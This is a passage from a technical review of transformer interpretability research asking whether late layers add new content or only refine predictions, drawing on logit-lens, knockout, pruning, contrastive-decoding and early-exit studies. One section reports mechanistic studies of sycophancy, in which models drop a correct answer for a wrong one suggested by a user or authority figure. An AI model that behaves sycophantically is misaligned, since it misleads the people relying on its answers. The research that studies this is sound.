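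Demotion is more complicated because it can change the content of a prediction for reasons of fit. When L10H7 lowers "love" and "war" takes the lead, the head is applying a rule that it applies to almost any word that has already appeared, but the new leading word has a different meaning. In the table of three candidates, lowering the first candidate's logit by 1 put the second in the lead, although nothing had raised the second's logit. If the first had started at 0.90, it would have stayed well ahead.

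Some of the hypothesis's four claims can therefore be true here while others are false. The claim about kind is false whenever demoting one token puts a token with different content first. The claim about source can still be true, because the late layers can determine which of two answers ranks first without supplying either. L10H7 adds only the information that "love" has occurred before to this position, and other components must already have made "war" a candidate.

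It is hard to judge from these studies how often late layers change the leading token. In the sentences about John and Mary, the suppressing heads lower the score of "John", but not enough to change the model's answer. The late MLPs in Chinchilla also leave the answer in place, but the method guarantees this. McGrath and colleagues tracked the token that finished first, so their results would not show whether a late MLP had pushed another token out of first place. *Copy Suppression* mainly reports loss and KL divergence, neither of which measures whether the leading token changed. A direct test would be to remove L10H7's effect on the logits over ordinary text, count how often the leading token changes, and sort those changes by whether they affect content or form.

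## The view that late layers still supply content

The content view mainly disputes the claim about source, which is that late layers bring no new content to a position. Refuting this claim requires showing that the content was absent from the position before the late layers. A late jump in a layer reading isn't enough, because the content may already have been there in a form that the lens missed, or readable but ranked below other candidates.

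### Copying a word from earlier in the text

*interpreting GPT*, the post that started the refinement view, also contains an example against it. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a short text about the meanings of "plasma" in which the phrase "when people say" occurs twice, followed by "plasma" both times. The model correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word ranks far down the logit-lens readings until the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, because a simple rule (once the text starts repeating, continue the repetition) would have given the answer much sooner.

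Attention can bring in a word this late because every layer has attention heads. Copying the word after a repeated phrase typically takes two heads. The first works at the first "plasma" and records there that the previous word was "say". The second, called an induction head, works at the second "say". It attends to the first "plasma" because of that record and adds "plasma" to the stream. The induction head has to be in a later layer than the first head, but it can be as late as the last layer.

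At the first "plasma", the logit lens ranks the input token much higher across the layers than at most other positions, so a late attention head can copy it. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens for this purpose, but noted that "G" and "PT" were not preserved nearly as well in the passage about GPT-3.

"Plasma" was probably absent from the second "say" until the late layers. The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2, but an attention head could have copied the word earlier in a form that the lens did not detect. Cutting the attention from the second "say" to the first "plasma" in only the last few layers would distinguish these possibilities. nostalgebraist did not intervene on the model, and this example is a single prompt. In another example, where a text repeated exactly, the upper half of GPT-2 picked up the pattern, while the lower half still showed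 no sign of it after several repetitions.

Results on longer inputs are similar. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) used the logit lens on questions whose answer was in one of several documents in the prompt. The correct token usually reached first place in the middle or later layers. It took more layers to stay there when the relevant document was in the middle of a long input. The study is small and uses only one lens, so its results are ambiguous in the same way as the "plasma" example.

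### Retrieving a fact about the subject

Factual recall offers much better evidence, because researchers have blocked attention between tokens in experiments. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They tested the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

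Attention knockout sets the attention weight between two chosen positions to zero over a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J). Stopping the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which specifies the relation being asked about, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drop at lower layers. So the last position first receives information about the relation and later about the subject.

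This is stronger evidence than any layer reading. If a position has no information about Beats Music, its hidden state cannot contain the right owner in any format, so no lens could find it there and any answer would be a guess. The knockout doesn't prove that the position had received nothing earlier, since 40% of the probability could survive. But later heads may have made up for some of the loss, as in the self-repair experiments on Chinchilla, so the 60% loss may be an underestimate.

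Before this transfer, the early MLPs have already gathered facts about the subject at the last token of its name. By the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens that the logit lens gives at that position are related to the subject, such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" for Iron Man. Cancelling the early MLPs lowers the share of related tokens by about 88%.

Attention then picks out one of these facts. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to each attention layer's update at the last position. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention update had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. When the last position could not attend to the subject, the attention figure dropped to 30.2%.

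For many prompts, late attention probably only delivers a fact that the early MLPs looked up, but two results complicate this account. The answer had an average rank of about 1,000 at the subject's position when attention extracted it, so the heads do more than copy the leading token, although a few answers ranked very far down could account for much of that average. Some heads also seem to store facts in their own weights. Geva and colleagues worked out which tokens each head promotes when it attends to a given token. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its top ten tokens for part of the subject's name. In GPT-2, about 150 heads contained such associations, most of them between layers 24 and 45. The calculation is only approximate because it uses the tokens' input vectors instead of the hidden states that the heads actually receive.

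*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen and DeepSeek models, unlike in older models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the subject's last token. This difference affects which components gather the facts, but not whether a late attention head has to retrieve them.

### Contrasting late layers with earlier ones

If late layers add facts, a model's answers might improve when one gives extra weight to whatever the late layers changed. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, built a decoding method on this idea. At each step, it picks the earlier layer whose logit-lens reading differs most from the final output, and scores each token by

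score(t) = log p_final(t) − log p_early(t)

DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability. Otherwise it would pick a nonsense token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Washington State. An early layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.40 and "Olympia" 0.02, and the final output gives them 0.45 and 0.30. Ordinary decoding picks "Seattle", but DoLa picks "Olympia" because its probability rose by a factor of 15, while that of "Seattle" rose by a factor of only 1.1.

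Chuang and colleagues supported the idea with readings from LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers. When the model wrote that Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986, the readings for the name and the year stayed far from the final output even in the upper layers. The readings for function words, and for words copied from the question, hardly changed after the middle layers. The opposite happened with "plasma", so copying doesn't always happen late.

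They then ran the model on news text with labelled names and recorded which earlier layer differed most from the output. For tokens in names, it was one of layers 20 to 30 in 59% of cases, compared with 22% for other tokens. This shows that names and other words behave differently, but not that a fact arrives at layer 30. The divergence measure approaches its maximum whenever two distributions barely overlap, so if ten layers all barely overlap with the output, tiny differences decide which one counts as the most different.

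The first results showed large gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 26.9% to 40.8% for LLaMA-7B and from 34.8% to 49.2% for LLaMA-65B. The gains were at most about 4 points on FACTOR, where the model has to pick the accurate continuation of a passage.

However, results in the paper's appendix weaken the link between the method's gains and knowledge in the late layers. LLaMA-7B gained 6.6 points on the strictest measure of multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and it still gained 6.0 when Chuang and colleagues contrasted the output with the input vectors alone, before any layer had run. Most of this benefit therefore didn't depend on separating late layers from middle ones. For FACTOR and maths problems, the best layers to contrast with were in the lower part of the model.

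*Steering off Course* repeated the multiple-choice test on ten models and corrected a scoring flaw. The original code added up scores that were not true log-probabilities, which can favour answers because of their length. The table shows each model's results with the best settings found. "Top answer" is the percentage of questions on which the true answer gets the highest probability, and "true share" is the percentage of probability that goes to true answers.

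| Model | Top answer, normal → DoLa | True share, normal → DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 |

Other tests are mostly consistent with this. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DoLa raises Gemma-7B's top-answer score from 31.5% to 36.8%, so the gains are not confined to Llama 1 and Pythia. But *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) found no sign of a gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best of seven layer settings for DoLa scored 60% on 200 questions, against 61% for ordinary decoding, though that is a difference of only two questions and Sun had to rewrite the method for this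 model.

DoLa's gains have not held up on most later models. *Steering off Course* suggests a reason. In the four models whose curves it shows in the main text, true and false answers both have low probabilities in the early layers and then rise at the same layer. Because late layers promote both kinds of answer, subtracting an early layer's predictions doesn't help pick out the true ones. This pattern fits late conversion at least as well as late retrieval. Late layers may still contain facts, but DoLa's early success is now only weak evidence that they do.

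### Questions that need two steps

If one fact depends on another, the model has to find the other fact first. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model that doesn't take a shortcut has to identify John Lennon (the "bridge entity") and then his wife, Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) built 82,020 such questions and studied where six models carry out each step. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", since those might need no intermediate step.

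They used Patchscopes rather than a lens. This method has the model describe its own hidden state. It copies the state into the last position of a new prompt, which lists short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model then writes a description of whatever the copied state represents. If the description names Yoko Ono, the state counts as containing the answer. The table gives average depths, as a share of all layers, for questions the models answered correctly. The last column gives the depth at which the predicted token first ranks highest when an MLP's update is read through the unembedding.

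| Model | Bridge entity found in the subject | Answer found at the last position | MLP update promotes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 28% | 51% | 79% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 19% | 42% | 83% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 28% | 42% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 34% | 38% | 85% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 17% | 44% | 64% |
| Pythia 12B | 14% | 38% | 62% |

The order fits a two-step computation, but the estimated depth of the second step depends heavily on the method. In LLaMA 3 70B, Patchscopes detects Yoko Ono about 38% of the way through the layers, while MLP updates don't promote her name until about 85%. If the Patchscopes result is right, the answer is already present at the earlier depth in a form that the unembedding can't decode, and late layers only convert it into a token.

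But Patchscopes may find the answer too early, because it runs the copied state through more of the model's layers. If the state contains only "the spouse of John Lennon", those layers could compute her name. The tuned lens has the same problem in a milder form. Biran and colleagues also counted a success if any of three attempts at any target layer produced the right name. The second step probably happens between the two depths in the table, a range that includes much of the second half of most of these models.

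The same study used an intervention called back-patching to test whether late layers can do the second step. Biran and colleagues saved a hidden state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the model from there, so the state went through some layers a second time. They tried this on questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. For 32–66% of these questions, depending on the model and the position, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

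This result uses the best pair of layers for each question, chosen afterwards, so it shows what back-patching can achieve, not how well it works in practice. Some of the successes could also be luck. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of questions would have at least one success. But the successes form a pattern that luck alone would not produce. In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at the last position worked best from upper layers into lower ones.

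Biran and colleagues conclude that some failures occur because the model identifies John Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact about his wife. In four of the six models, the bridge entity (Lennon in this example) appeared later on average for wrong answers than for right ones, although the difference was often small. This partly supports the refinement view, because feeding a later layer's state back into an earlier layer would not help so much if late layers could look up facts as well as early ones. Late layers seem to take part in the second step, but they are less able to retrieve the fact it requires.

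Later work supports this account of the failures. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) finds that in Qwen2.5, the second step starts to read the bridge entity at layer 10, and attributes failures to bridge entities that become available too late. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026), a study of looped models, which run the same layers several times, cites evidence that letting lower layers attend to higher ones improves answers to multi-step questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in a small looped model, the answer begins to rise in the logit lens at layer 6, just as the relation for the second step begins to fade.

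With more steps, the order breaks down. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with two to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to a two-step question appeared at the last position at layer 10 on average, after the bridge entity had appeared in the subject at about layer 5. For four-step questions, the final answer appeared at about layer 4, before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, and that deeper attention layers select from them. They used only questions for which the model answered the whole question and every step correctly, but this doesn't exclude lucky associations, and a four-step question often ends in something easy to guess, such as a large country. But if the answer really is available at layer 4, late layers have to rank it above the other candidates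 rather than supply it.

It is also unclear how often models complete two steps within a single pass. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained a large set of models under controlled conditions and asked them for a birth year that they could find only by first identifying another person. Most models did little better than guessing. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and putting 500 tokens of unrelated text before the question removed most of it. Larger models can do more, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with its three-step sum. But for models of the size used in most of these studies, two-step questions are a demanding special case, and results on them are weak evidence of what late layers do on an ordinary token.

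### Late layers that replace a correct answer

Late layers can also make a prediction worse. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task before the question, with either correct or consistently wrong labels. In one simple version, the examples label "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", and the model then has to label "beet".

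"Overthinking the Truth" uses the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer when the examples in the prompt have correct or wrong labels. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same in both cases. After the "critical layers", it kept rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 of 28 for almost every dataset. When the labels were wrong, stopping Llama 2 7B after layer 19 of 32 gave better results than running the full model on all 14 datasets.

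To find the cause, they set parts of the upper layers to zero. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy after they did this above layer 16.

| Removed above layer 16 | Wrong examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention and MLPs | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Attention accounts for nearly all of the harm, as expected if late heads copy the wrong labels from the examples. Halawi and colleagues identified five heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the question. These heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's. Removing them closed 38.9% of the gap between wrong and correct examples on average, while removing five random heads made little difference. Removing whole late layers had a much smaller effect in the other two models for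 which they report it (2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX).

The last column of the table supports the refinement view. With correct examples, the layers above layer 16 add only 1.5 points, so GPT-J's classifications are nearly always settled by that layer.

Before the critical layers, the correct answer was present, at least in a weak sense. For tasks with two labels, Halawi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was above its own median over the dataset. This corrects for a lens that is biased toward one label throughout, but the right label need not have been the more probable of the two. The wrong label was in the prompt from the start and may well have been a candidate too. The position lacked the information that these examples attach "sport" to vegetables, and late attention brings that in.

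So the claims about source and kind both fail here, but the late layers are still fitting the prediction to its context, because "sport" is the likely next word in a document that calls every vegetable a sport. The experiment is a problem for the idea that fitting the context leaves the content unchanged.

### Reversals in newer models

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reports a replication on a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B. The model was given eight examples that all had the label "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The logit lens preferred "dog" to "cat" on nearly 100% of test items at layers 9 to 11 of 16, and on none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model encodes the right answer and then overrides it. But the lens test used only items for which "dog" is right, so a lens that preferred "dog" at those layers for any input would also score 100%. With balanced examples, the score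 fell from about 100% to 49%, which suggests that the middle readings did favour "dog" too much. Readings for descriptions of cats would show whether the lens preferred "dog" regardless of the input.

Liu also ran patching experiments, which don't depend on the lens. In Pythia-1B, copying the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 (of 16) from a run with balanced examples restored 98% of the probability that "dog" had lost. Patching MLPs had almost no effect. These results support the finding that attention in the middle and upper layers brings in the misleading label, whether or not the right answer was the top prediction before that.

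Other recent studies look at sycophancy, where a model gives a wrong answer because the user has suggested it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) uses the logit lens and activation patching to trace the change to late layers. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a physician's wrong hint overtakes the correct answer at layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma, whose curves the paper describes in detail, the hint has no measurable effect on the readings before layer 28.

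Not every model shows this pattern. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that the preference for the correct answer peaks 73% of the way through the layers in Gemma-2-2B and 94% of the way through in Mistral-7B, then weakens, but Llama-3.1-70B shows no such peak. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a model in which no answer stands out before layer 16. After that, the correct answer rises if the user has given no opinion; otherwise, the user's answer rises. This model has already processed the opinion by the time it retrieves an answer, so the wrong answer doesn't replace a correct one.

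### How much refinement can absorb

Supporters of refinement can reply that late layers mostly move content rather than create it. "Plasma" was already in the prompt, and early layers had gathered facts about Beats Music before attention moved one to the last position. This reply defends only the weaker claim that the content exists somewhere in the model by the halfway point. That claim fits these cases fairly well, except for the heads that seem to store facts in their own weights and the second steps that finish late. But it doesn't show that late layers refine an existing guess, because the last position has no good guess to refine if it hasn't yet received anything about Beats Music.

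A better reply is that much of this happens earlier in newer models. In GPT-2, the heads that hold facts are mostly between 50% and 94% of the way up. In LLaMA 3 8B and 70B, Biran and colleagues first detected critical information moving to the last position at about a third of the depth. That marks only the start of the transfer, but in the arithmetic example of Csordás and colleagues, it seemed to be over by the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. The sycophancy results limit this reply, since the hint took effect 67% of the way up in Gemma-2-9B and 81% in Qwen3-8B.

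The late choice between answer options that Gupta and colleagues describe doesn't bear on source at all, because the options are already candidates.

The claim about source is false as a rule for the whole second half of the layers in GPT-2 and GPT-J, where the evidence is causal. It is probably also false for several current models when the prompt contains something misleading. It could still be true of most tokens. All these experiments use prompts that need a fact, a copied word or a label, and none of them measures how often ordinary text needs one. Attention knockout could measure this directly, by blocking every position's attention to earlier positions in the upper half of the layers, running the model on ordinary text, and counting how often the content of the top prediction changes.

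There is little evidence that the final layers themselves supply content. The main evidence is the "plasma" example, which comes from one prompt read with one lens, and the last step of Claude's sum. The peak at 94% in Mistral-7B shows an answer falling in the ranking near the top of the model, which does not require new content.

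## What is lost when late layers are removed or skipped

If late layers only adjust form and confidence, a model without them should still give the right answers, but in clumsier text and with poorly calibrated probabilities. Engineers have tested this many times because a model with fewer layers needs less computation. The results depend heavily on the task. Some models can lose 40% of their layers and still choose the right option in a multiple-choice exam, but losing one or two can ruin a long mathematical solution. The text these models produce is also often fluent but wrong, which is the reverse of the prediction.

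### Removing up to half the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of neighbouring layers from seven open models with 32 to 80 layers. To choose a block, they measured how far it turns the hidden state at the last token of a text:

d = arccos(cosine between the state entering the block and the state leaving it) / π

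The distance d is 0 if the direction stays the same and 0.5 if the two states are at right angles. The researchers deleted the block with the smallest average distance, joined the layers on either side of it, and then repaired the model by training small add-on matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. The best block to delete was usually in the upper part of the model but below the last layer, because blocks that included the last layer changed the state's direction more than almost any others.

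On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, the repaired Llama 2 models stayed close to their original accuracy until 45–55% of their layers were removed, then dropped to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removing about 35% of the layers in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, deleting layers from the second-to-last one downwards without measuring any distances. Accuracy soon fell to near chance without repair, but with repair it nearly matched that of the more careful method. Removing 40% of Llama 2 70B leaves the first 47 layers and the last one, and the repaired model still answered MMLU questions about as well as the original. The few hundred million tokens of general web text used for repair can hardly have retaught the model what MMLU tests, so these results are good evidence that the removed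 layers weren't needed to supply that knowledge.

After repair, however, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and in proportion to the number of layers removed. This fits the finding of Csordás and colleagues that layers in the second half contribute to the current token but depend little on one another, since removing a layer would then lose roughly that layer's own contribution. The loss did not jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed, so a repaired model can predict web text almost as well as before and yet be unable to answer exam questions.

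Removing any layers lowered scores on two other tests, the GSM8K maths problems and HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. Gromov and colleagues suggest that early layers store knowledge and late layers are needed for reasoning.

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar method in the same month. It scores each layer separately by its "Block Influence", which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, and deletes the layers with the lowest scores. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method keeps up to 85% of a model's accuracy when 20–30% of its layers are removed.

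The layers that such rankings mark as least important are mostly in the upper part of the model. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) ranked the layers of an instruction-tuned model using four different sample texts, and layers 22 to 29 were the eight least important each time. However, *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites a finding that in Llama and Qwen models, the layers that look redundant can change substantially with the objective used to rank them. The angle, like the length of an update, doesn't determine a layer's effect on the output.

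### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

Multiple-choice tests require very little of a model, because the usual scoring method compares only the probabilities of the listed options. Suppose the correct answer is A, and a damaged model assigns a probability of 0.0004 to "A", 0.0003 to "B", 0.0001 each to "C" and "D", and nearly all the rest to "the". The model gets full marks, although it would almost never have written "A".

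In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that the scoring method changes which layers seem important. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in two ways. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the first few layers seemed important. Removing middle and late layers also caused large drops when the model had to write out its answer.

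Gromov and colleagues had earlier found a different result. When Llama 2 70B wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy again stayed roughly flat as they removed layers. But they had repaired the model, and even the intact model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% when it answered directly. Because the written reasoning wasn't helping the model, the test is weak evidence about whether late layers are needed for reasoning.

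Removing layers harms long answers far more than short ones. Wang and colleagues used ShortGPT to remove layers from Qwen3-8B and found that accuracy on MMLU declined gradually. Accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition whose solutions run to thousands of tokens, fell sharply after they removed a single layer and was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. Another reasoning model, s1.1-7B, often got stuck in loops after losing one layer. On one problem it correctly found the prime number 17, then kept repeating the same sentence about what 17 divides. Training the pruned models on up to 10,000 worked solutions did not restore their ability to benefit from longer reasoning.

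Part of this fragility may come from answer length alone. If a model with a layer removed has a 0.1% chance at each token of making an error that ruins the answer, it avoids such errors 99.9% of the time in a one-token answer, 82% of the time in a 200-token answer, and 0.7% of the time in a 5,000-token answer. A collapse in AIME scores could therefore result from very slight damage to each prediction, and it doesn't establish that the missing layer performed any mathematical computation.

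Sampling a model many times helps show whether it solves a problem rarely or never. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, removed layers from current models without repairing them afterwards. They gave each model up to 2,048 attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the number of problems solved at least once. The extra attempts recovered very little. With half its layers removed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept an average of 9.4% of its original coverage across four maths and coding tests, and GLM-4.7-Flash kept 5.4%. With only 30% of its layers removed, Qwen solved three of 30 AIME problems at least once, compared with 29 for the intact model.

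Song and Zheng chose these layers for their small effect on perplexity, so they were not necessarily late ones. In the paper's appendix, they compare this method with removing late layers other than the final group. With two of its 47 layers (4%) removed, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 90% of AIME problems at least once when they chose the layers by perplexity. It solved only 10% when they removed late layers, which are among the worst ones to remove from this model.

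### Fluent text with wrong numbers

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors that pruned models make. In one example, a model's wording and method were intact after pruning, but its answer was wrong. It correctly worked out that Gary has 32 chickens and that each lays six eggs a day, then gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192.

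To rule out the effect of length, researchers used sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the answer is a single digit that the model must rank first immediately. Removing a quarter of the layers reduced average accuracy across three model families from 72.5% to 29%. Repair training on answers written by the intact model raised it to 51.1%, recovering about half of the loss. A similarly repaired Llama kept around 90% of its accuracy on tests that only require comparing given options, but 63.4% on writing tasks.

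Even when Shrestha and colleagues trained all the weights of the pruned models on GSM8K problems, the models did not fully recover. Llama scored 51.5%, up from 0.9% after pruning but well below its original 79.3%. A public model made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B still had trouble with one-digit sums after nearly 100 billion tokens of further training.

Removing a single layer often harmed a model's answers without harming its fluency, or the reverse. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing some layers caused steep drops in maths or coding performance, while the text stayed about as varied as before. With layer 24 of its 32 layers removed, Mistral 7B still gave a valid answer but then rambled on. Only the Mistral result fits the hypothesis that the last layers mainly adjust token probabilities to fit the context. The arithmetic results count against the hypothesis more clearly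 in Qwen, where removing deeper layers caused the errors, than in Llama, where the layers that mattered most for single-digit sums were near the middle of the model.

Late layers handle some aspects of grammatical form. Removing layer 23 of Qwen's 28 layers sharply increased the number of unbalanced brackets in the code it wrote. Other grammatical work seems to happen earlier. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) removed single layers and counted how often the predicted next token stayed the same. Removing a layer changed the prediction more often in sentences with subordinate clauses than in sentences with coordinate clauses, and this difference was usually clearer in earlier layers.

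The evidence supports the prediction about confidence somewhat better. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro et al., 2026) removed up to 16 attention sublayers from five models, starting with those that changed the hidden state least, which were mostly later ones. The paper measured calibration error by grouping answers by the model's confidence, then averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups. Accuracy often held steady while the calibration error fluctuated and often grew. This fits the idea that late attention mostly affects confidence, at least on tests with a fixed set of labels.

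Even accuracy on such tests can change for reasons unrelated to understanding. Removing a single attention sublayer from Llama 2 7B raised its accuracy on film reviews from 62% to 78%, probably because the sublayer had been pushing the model towards one of the two labels.

Removing late MLPs harms a model much more than removing late attention sublayers. Tropeano and colleagues cite earlier results for Mistral 7B in which removing eight attention sublayers lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%, while removing eight MLPs lowered it to 53.4%.

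### What late MLP weights add

Instead of deleting a sublayer, one can simplify it. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced a method called LASER that does this to one weight matrix at a time. The singular value decomposition, which Stolfo and colleagues used on the unembedding, also lets one write a matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

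Each piece measures how much of direction v the input contains, multiplies that amount by σ, and adds that much of direction u to the output. LASER keeps the pieces with the largest σ and deletes the rest, sometimes 99% of the total.

This made GPT-J's answers to factual questions worse when applied to MLP matrices in the early layers, but better from about layer 20 onward. On CounterFact, a set of facts with one-token answers, such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the best single change raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. Accuracy improved most for facts that appear rarely in the training data.

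When the unmodified model got one of these questions wrong, it often answered with a common word like "the" or "of". To see what the weak pieces contributed, Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only those pieces in the matrix. The model then gave either common words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language. They suggest that the weak pieces contain conflicting answers, and that combining these with the strong pieces produces a common word.

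For example, suppose the strong pieces add 3 to the logit of "French" and 2 to that of "the", while the weak pieces add 0.5 to "French", 1 to "German" and 2 to "the". Together they put "the" ahead of "French" by 4 to 3.5, but removing the weak pieces puts "French" ahead by 3 to 2.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) supports part of this account. It describes the generic words as ones that tend to follow the previous word in any context, as "the" follows "in". Late MLPs therefore seem to add, among other things, a general preference for likely continuations, much as the token frequency neurons of Stolfo and colleagues do.

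This preference is useful on ordinary text. Deleting the weak pieces raised GPT-J's perplexity on its training data from 4.8 to as much as 5.0, so the average probability of the correct token fell by about 4%. Some of the gain on CounterFact may also be only a change of wording, because a model that begins its answer with "the" might still go on to name the right language, although answers that name a wrong language are harder to explain this way.

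LASER doesn't show that the right answer was present before the late layer, since the strong pieces of the same matrix may have supplied it. The effect is also uneven. The best change raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on CounterFact only from 35.6% to 37.6%. GPT-J did not improve on HotPotQA, which requires longer answers.

### Stopping early

Early exit leaves the model intact but skips the remaining layers whenever an intermediate prediction looks certain enough. CALM, a 2022 method by Schuster and colleagues, applies this test to each token by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two successors. LayerSkip retrains the model while randomly dropping layers, which makes its intermediate states more usable. River-LLM needs no retraining and has made mathematical reasoning and coding 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast.

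Kaplan measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B can output a token halfway through its 28 layers. He trained a map like the tuned lens for layer 14 and let the model output a token there if the map gave that token a high enough probability. He set the threshold so that 90% of these early tokens were acceptable, meaning among the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the full model's probability. With this threshold, the model could stop at layer 14 for 96% of tokens in arithmetic word problems, 57% in customer-service replies, 29% in Python code, 22% in English explanations and 8% in explanations of the same topics in Chinese. The low figure for Chinese fits the evidence that Llama 2 selects the output language in its late layers.

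These shares don't measure how many tokens the model can produce early without changing the output. An acceptable token can differ from the one the full model would have chosen, and about one in ten of the tokens produced early isn't acceptable. In a 200-token answer to an arithmetic problem, that would be about 19 unacceptable tokens.

Kaplan tested how exiting early affects answers by giving three models 60 arithmetic problems, again with the exit halfway through the layers. The share of tokens that exited early is in brackets.

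| Model | All layers | Exit above 0.7 probability | Exit above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 correct | 10 (55%) | 11 (46%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 correct | 12 (69%) | 34 (57%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 correct | 28 (78%) | 40 (74%) |

When asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on five gallons, the 7B model still produced text in the form of a worked solution. It wrote that one has to divide, then gave "Miles: 1000". Perhaps five tokens in such an answer state the result, so the error barely changes an average over all tokens. The tokens for which computation can safely stop at an earlier layer are mostly the easy ones around the result.

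Confidence does not reliably identify these tokens. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that early layers were often overconfident in wrong answers, and therefore allowed exits only from layer 16 of 32 onward. Stopping every token early is worse. When Kaplan did this halfway up a 24-layer model, the text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens, because each odd token became part of the context for the next.

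Early exit also makes the arithmetic results harder to interpret. Later tokens normally attend to the upper-layer states of earlier ones, which are missing if the model exited early on those tokens. Kaplan's system estimates these states from the exit layer, so a wrong digit could come from a poor estimate rather than from skipping the late layers at the digit itself. A test that skipped the late layers only at the digits would separate these two causes.

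### Weakening layers to reduce false statements

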